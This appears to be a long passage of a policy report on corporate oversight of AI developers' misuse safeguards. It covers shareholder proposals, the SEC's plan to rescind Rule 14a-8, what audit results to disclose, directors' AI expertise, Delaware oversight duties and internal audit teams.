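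| Microsoft | A report on how well its human rights checks work, including whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% in 2025; next vote due 8 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | A human rights assessment of data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia | Over 27% in 2025 |

Boards at these companies routinely recommend voting against such proposals. Glass Lewis also names Shopify, Apple, IBM, Block and Tesla among the companies that have faced AI proposals since 2025.

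None of these proposals asks for an independent audit of source code or misuse safeguards. The Microsoft proposal on human rights comes closest, because it asks whether the company's checks catch harmful customers. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of nuns, is leading it for a second year. The filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million last year. In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review of the Israeli military's use of its services. The filers say the summary explained neither the review's method nor its specific findings. An audit report with the same gaps would be of little use. In a related request in 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta how they would measure the effectiveness of their efforts against AI-generated misinformation.

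The low figures at Alphabet and Meta partly reflect the founders' votes. If Meta's founder votes his 60.8% against a proposal, the proposal can get at most 39.2%. So the 10.2% for the data proposal represents about 26% of everyone else's votes, or more if some shareholders didn't vote. At Alphabet, 12.3% out of a possible 47.1% also comes to about 26%. Excluding the founders' votes also removes most of the gap between companies on the emissions report, raising support to about 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta, close to Amazon's 18.4%.

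Outside shareholders still voted mostly with the boards. Even after the correction, only about 8% of them voted for Alphabet's audit committee to formally oversee AI. The proposal's filers objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from two board committees' written responsibilities in October 2025, while it was spending more than $75 billion a year, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Glass Lewis infers that investors won't override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and suggests that some may have thought audit committees were already overloaded.

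Founders' votes can also keep a topic off future ballots. A company can exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in the past five years and the latest vote was under 15% in favor. After three votes, the threshold is 25%. Alphabet and Meta could therefore exclude the data proposal for the next three years, although it won about a quarter of the votes not controlled by the founders. A proposal at Meta would need nearly two-thirds of the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control to reach 25%.

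### The SEC's plan to drop the rule

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, an assurance that they wouldn't recommend enforcement. The staff refused in 89 of their 290 responses in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Gibson Dunn, a law firm, files more than a fifth of all these requests for companies.

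On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most requests. A company that declared it had a "reasonable basis" for excluding a proposal would automatically receive a letter of no objection. The staff would still answer requests about whether state law allows purely advisory proposals. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested in October that Delaware companies might be able to exclude such proposals under state law. No company tried this in the 2026 season. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering these requests too.

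Companies filed only 179 exclusion requests in the 2026 season, down from 378, though many investors had expected them to exclude proposals freely. Companies excluded 26% of all proposals, almost the same share as the year before. The change did matter at Amazon. Four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude in 2025 reached the ballot, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

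Without the SEC to settle them, more disputes over shareholder proposals went to court. Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026) describes several. New York State's pension fund won an order forcing the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation. A judge let the insurer UnitedHealth exclude a request for a report on the effects of its acquisitions, because it was too broad and amounted to micromanagement. Large investors did fairly well in court, but someone with $2,000 of shares is unlikely to hire a lawyer. In March 2026 the investor groups Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and As You Sow sued the SEC, arguing that it had weakened shareholders' rights without proper notice.

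In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority. Abolishing it would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. A shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting and collect votes for it independently, but that costs far more than having the company print it. The SEC would also give managers more freedom to cast the votes shareholders entrust to them on such proposals, though a shareholder could opt out.

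Supporters of the plan can point out that states already decide most questions about who runs a company, and that shareholders reject most proposals on social topics. Social proposals averaged 5.6% support in the 2026 season, by Gibson Dunn's count. But governance proposals averaged 34.4%, so shareholders also use the rule to make requests that many investors want.

SOC Investment Group, an organisation of activist investors, strongly opposes the plan. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports warnings of a "race to bottom" between states competing to attract companies. Since 2025, for example, Texas has allowed some listed companies to require that anyone filing a proposal own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company, whereas a shareholder could meet the federal threshold with $2,000.

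The rule still applies. The SEC gave the public 60 days to comment after the plan's official publication, and must adopt a final version before anything changes. Webb and Gambetta quote experts who think a lawsuit could then pause the change. Companies can also keep the system voluntarily, as Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Anthropic's shareholders have no such assurance, and their first annual meeting has not yet taken place.

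### Voting against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors they blame for poor oversight, or nominate others. Even shareholders with a small stake can succeed if nobody controls the company. In 2021 an investment fund, Engine No. 1, owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. A similar campaign over AI safeguards is possible at Microsoft or Amazon, but couldn't succeed at Meta without the support of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

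Large investors rarely vote against directors over disclosure. Institutional Shareholder Services, a leading proxy adviser, warned that it might recommend votes against directors whose companies excluded shareholder proposals without a clear explanation. According to Gibson Dunn, it didn't recommend votes against any director for that reason in the 2026 season.

### Which demands are reasonable

Shareholders need to know whether a competent auditor checked the safeguards and what the auditor found, but not how to defeat the safeguards. This distinction makes most disclosure demands easy to judge.

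| Demand | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's name, fees and other business with the company | Yes | Listed companies already publish what they pay their accounting auditors |
| The products, versions and dates that the audit covered, and what it left out | Yes | A clean report on one product may say nothing about another |
| The auditor's access, and any requests the company refused | Yes, in general terms | Readers need this to judge how much confidence the conclusion deserves |
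| Material findings, and whether the company has fixed them | Yes, after a fixed period for repairs | Attackers could exploit a detailed finding before the repair |
| Number of serious incidents | Yes, with a definition and the amount of use | A bare count can rise because use is growing |
| Safeguard measures, such as wrongly blocked requests or time to a ban | Yes, with the sample size and method | Investors can't compare companies without them |
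| Results for each type of misuse | Only in broad terms | The weakest category tells attackers where to start |
| Source code and weights | No | Rivals could copy them, and few shareholders could learn anything from them |
| Thresholds, missed requests and working jailbreaks | No | They would help attackers directly |

Companies like to publish totals, but a rising total can reflect more use rather than worse safeguards, so they should also report how much their models are used. If serious incidents rise from 10 one year to 20 the next while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. OpenAI gave no measure of use with its count of referrals to law enforcement. The definition of a serious incident also has to stay the same, since a company can halve its reported incidents by defining "serious" more narrowly.

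Deciding who should see safeguard test results is hardest when they are broken down by subject. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model's safeguards were far weaker on other subjects than on biology. Investors would want to know about such a gap, but criminals could exploit the same information. A company could give the auditor and the board the current figures, and publish the gap once it had closed it. If it never closes the gap, the auditor should at least be free to say that protection is materially weaker in some areas.

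The wording of a proposal would affect its chances. Asking the company to run particular tests on particular classifiers would probably count as micromanagement. Asking for "full transparency" about AI could be too broad, as the judge found in the UnitedHealth case. A proposal with better prospects might ask for a yearly public summary of an independent audit of misuse safeguards, covering the first six items in the table and leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Investors who normally defer to the board could support that without telling managers how to build the product.

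Shareholders who request disclosure would be asking for something new even from the companies that signed the White House accord. Those companies have already agreed to hire auditors, but under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the board.

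## Whether boards need directors who understand AI

Under the White House accord, auditors report to an independent committee of each company's board. The companies aim to have these committees meeting by the end of January 2027. The reports will have little effect unless committee members can understand them and overrule managers who disagree. A retired bank executive, for example, may be good at reading accounts but not know what makes a jailbreak test hard.

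### What a board has to do with an audit

Suppose an auditor finds an automated attack that gets past a company's classifier and recommends holding back a model due out in nine days. Managers reply that the attack takes hundreds of thousands of queries and that the company would ban the attacker long before the attack succeeded. To decide who is right, the directors have to find out whether the auditor's accounts were exempt from bans, how quickly the company has banned similar accounts in the past, and whether an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

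| The board's job | What it mostly takes | Possible without a technical director? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the audit's scope | Knowing what could go wrong, and in which products | Yes, with an adviser whom managers didn't pick |
| Question the auditor | Knowing what to ask next after a technical answer | Partly, with training |
| Judge a disputed finding | Weighing technical evidence against managers' objections | Only with an independent adviser, and with difficulty at short notice |
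| Delay a release | Authority, and willingness to lose money | Yes |

An adviser may know far more about AI than any director, and Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert. But advisers mostly answer the questions they are asked, and they may not be present when a manager mentions that the company has relaxed a filter.

A specialist committee can spend more time on safeguards than a full board can, but its expertise is limited to that of its members. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 17% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 have a technology committee. Most companies have instead added technology to the work of an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

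### What Delaware law requires of directors

Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Since a 1996 case called *Caremark*, they have been able to win mainly by showing either that the directors never made a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring an important risk, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Such suits usually fail. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

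*Marchand v. Barnhill* was an exception. In 2015, a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, according to Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019). Managers told the directors about general operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. According to JD Supra, the court would not accept a reporting system that depended on managers' discretion when compliance was "essential and mission critical".

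The Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). A judge let the claims against the directors proceed in 2021, and the defendants settled for $237 million. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) points out that the settlement also included terms that had gone unnoticed, under which Boeing promised to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety.

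In August 2026 the same judge dismissed a second suit over Boeing's safety oversight. This time the company's records showed that the board had monitored safety closely and agreed to slow production for safety reasons, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The court judged the directors on their actions rather than on whether something had gone wrong.

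A court would probably treat the prevention of catastrophic misuse as mission critical for a company like Anthropic, whose main business is frontier AI. To protect itself legally, its board would want a committee with written responsibility for safeguards, scheduled reports that managers can't skip, a rule that serious incidents and audit findings go straight to directors, and minutes showing how the directors responded. If an auditor tells the committee that a classifier is failing and the directors do nothing, they have ignored a warning.

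However, courts apply the duty more readily to breaches of law than to business risks, and a customer's misuse of a model isn't necessarily a breach of law by the company. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework. The duty also doesn't require technical knowledge, so a board of non-specialists could satisfy a court by receiving regular reports and recording sensible questions in its minutes, even if it never noticed that the tests were too easy.

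### Financial experts and cybersecurity experts

The United States has twice considered making companies disclose whether their directors have specialist knowledge. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write such a rule for audit committees. The rule the SEC (2003) adopted requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert, name that person, and say whether they are independent of management. A company without an expert has to explain why but doesn't have to appoint one.

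The expert must have all five of these attributes:

1. An understanding of accounting principles and financial statements.
2. The ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates and reserves.
3. Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervising people who do.
4. An understanding of internal controls over financial reporting.
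5. An understanding of what an audit committee does.

The SEC's first draft would have accepted as experts only people who had prepared or audited financial statements. Companies complained that too few candidates would qualify, so the final rule also admits people such as investment analysts, whose job is to read those statements sceptically. But the SEC refused to let several members combine their expertise to count as one expert, and it warned companies not to assume that a chief executive qualifies. It also specified that being named an expert does not increase a director's legal liability.

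Nearly all listed companies now report having a financial expert on their board. Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, checked the filings of 1,000 randomly chosen American companies. Every one disclosed a financial expert, but fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. Disclosure alone may not have produced the difference, because stock exchanges have their own rules on financial knowledge.

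In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies also disclose any cybersecurity expertise on their boards. Supporters said investors needed the information to vote on directors. Opponents replied that directors need broad skills for many changing risks, that there were too few specialists, and that recruiting one might take money from the security budget. Some also feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the named experts.

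The SEC (2023) dropped the proposal the following year. It was persuaded that managers do most of the work of designing and running cybersecurity, and that directors with general skills in risk and strategy often oversee it well, as they do other technical subjects. It also thought that directors' cybersecurity expertise might not matter to investors in every company, and that investors could learn enough from another part of the rule, which requires companies to describe how they manage and oversee cybersecurity risk.

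Those reasons are weaker for frontier AI developers. The cybersecurity rule would have covered thousands of companies, including some that face little risk from hackers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and misuse is a central risk for all of them. Together they would need perhaps one or two dozen specialist directors. The harder problem would be finding specialists who are independent, as it is with auditors.

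A rule for AI could adapt the SEC's five attributes of an audit committee financial expert. The AI expert would have to understand how safeguards work, be able to judge whether a safeguard test was hard enough, have run or closely evaluated such tests, know how the company controls releases, and understand the committee's role. A career selling AI software would not by itself qualify a director.

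### Whether experts improve oversight

The most relevant study concerns cybersecurity. Lowry and her co-authors interviewed 20 directors, with and without cybersecurity expertise, and 18 executives and consultants who support boards. Non-expert directors took the subject seriously and followed recommended practice, such as setting aside meeting time for the head of security. But the experts said boards without expertise often asked questions such as "How are we doing?" or, after an attack in the news, "Could that happen to us?" Some boards relied on the head of security to teach them how to oversee security, including what to measure.

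The study found that non-experts were worse at noticing when an executive had filtered a report, and less likely to consider this a problem. Non-experts generally believed their oversight was adequate, but experts who did the same things thought the non-experts' efforts were mostly symbolic. These are opinions from 38 people, and those who called for more experts on boards were often experts themselves. The study didn't measure whether companies with expert directors had fewer breaches.

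Accounting research measures outcomes more directly. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found that companies manipulated their earnings less when independent directors on the audit committee had worked in the company's industry. An earlier study, which Ferri summarises, found that share prices rose when a director with accounting expertise joined the audit committee. Better-run companies may choose better directors, so neither result proves that expertise was the cause.

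Specialists can also make a board worse. Shapira and Nili warn of "authority bias", in which the other directors defer to the specialist and stop thinking for themselves, and of "board washing", in which a company advertises its directors' skills to distract from how it behaves. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren found that companies performed better when their directors' skills overlapped more. They studied company performance rather than safety, but a lone AI specialist whom no other director can follow is an extreme case of skills that don't overlap.

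Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) consider boards' lack of cybersecurity expertise a failing, but they advise directors to choose and supervise strong security executives rather than become technical experts themselves. That approach fails when the board needs to know whether the executive is right. In the dispute over the automated attack, the safety chief may be the person the auditor is criticising. Two independent directors who understand the tests would be better than one, because each could challenge the other in front of the rest of the board.

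### How many boards have an AI expert

*AI in Focus in 2025* (Rizak and Lomax, 2025) found that 20% of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI expertise in 2024. This count appears to be the source of the 20.5% that one law firm has cited. EY's figure for the 2026 season of annual meetings is 37%. Only 2.7% of individual S&P 500 directors had AI expertise in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). *Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood from the index company MSCI, examined 1,120 large and medium-sized companies across developed countries.

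| Count | Date | Companies with an expert | Directors who are experts | What counted as expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizak and Lomax | 2024 | 20% | Not given | A past or present job or board seat at a company in AI "or relevant industry", an AI certificate, or an AI-related job title |
| Tufford and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 25% | 2% | Relevant professional or academic experience in the director's published biography |
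| PR Newswire | 2025 | Not given | 2.7% | AI expertise that the company disclosed |
| EY | 2026 | 37% | 5% | AI experience that the company cited for the director |

All four counts rely on what companies publish about their directors, and companies now publish more. Shapira and Nili found that the share of companies in their study with a published table of directors' skills rose from 14% in 2016 to 66% in 2022. Some of the rise in AI expertise may therefore come from companies rewriting directors' biographies. A lawyer who once sat on the board of an AI company counts as an expert under Rizak and Lomax's definition. None of the counts shows how many directors could question a red-team result.

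Tufford and colleagues also asked whether boards could use their experts. They counted an expert as "integrated" only if the director was independent, sat on fewer than four boards, had a meaningful role such as a committee seat, and had a financial interest in the company's long-term success. Only 14% of companies had such a director. Experts most often failed the test because they had no meaningful role.

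The financial test suits investors better than it suits a safety audit. A director passed by owning at least $150,000 of the company's shares or by being subject to a share-ownership policy. Someone with that much at stake has a reason to care about lawsuits, but also to want the model released on time.

### The boards of four AI developers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair at the time, Zico Kolter, was a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had published research on jailbreaks. He sat on the foundation's board and could observe the company's board meetings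 but not vote at them. On paper, this committee could do all four jobs, provided problems reach it. If managers ignored staff concerns before the Hugging Face break-in, as The New York Times reported, the committee would need a way to hear from staff directly.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors but don't approve releases. Under the company's 2025 safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the trust what they had decided. In 2025 the trustees came mainly from global health, charities and security policy rather than AI research. They don't need to understand classifiers if they choose directors who do. Anthropic's chief executive has deep technical knowledge and a board seat, but he can't independently judge a dispute between an auditor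 and his own staff.

Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees major risks, but shareholders have rejected a proposal to give it formal oversight of AI. The board has technical knowledge. In 2025 its chair was John Hennessy, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. But outsiders can't easily tell which directors would receive an audit of Gemini's safeguards, and the founders have enough votes to replace any director who delayed a launch.

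Meta's privacy committee is a useful precedent. When the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it had to create a committee of independent directors whom Mark Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and must gather evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers say. The same arrangement could cover misuse safeguards and would give the committee regular information that managers hadn't filtered, but the committee would need separate authority to delay a release.

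### An internal audit team that reports to the board

An outside auditor may visit once or twice a year, and an expert director may work a few days a month. A board can also have a full-time internal audit team, made up of employees who check how the company manages its risks and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. Most large listed companies have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use internal audit, and divides the subjects to be audited into three levels.

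| Level | What the team checks | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether classifiers hold up under attack | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, override a control or raise an alarm | Slowest | Low | Low |

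The head of the team would list the company's main risks and propose an audit plan for the coming months. The board committee would approve the plan and could add to it. The team would carry out the audits and report to the committee, ideally without managers present. It would later check whether managers had made the fixes they promised.

Major model releases came about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. The results of a yearly classifier check would therefore usually apply to an old product, though a yearly check of who can change the classifier's threshold might still be valid. The team could check governance once a year, monitor settings continuously, and bring in outside red-teamers before each release. Gomez and colleagues favour this mix of employees and outside specialists, led by an employee, because the company can keep its most sensitive material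 with its own staff.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to have the results reported to their board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide whether to give this responsibility to an internal team.

Internal auditors work for the company and may hope for promotion there, so they can't replace outsiders. Their independence is at greater risk in a company whose founder dominates the board. It helps if the committee, not the chief executive, hires the head of the internal audit team, sets their pay and decides when to dismiss them. The outside auditor can also test a sample of the team's work and tell the committee how far to rely on it.

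For a board with few technical directors, the team's most useful task may be to compare the managers' presentation with the underlying test results before each release and list anything important that the managers left out. Non-expert directors are bad at noticing such omissions, but they can read the list and ask the managers to explain each item.
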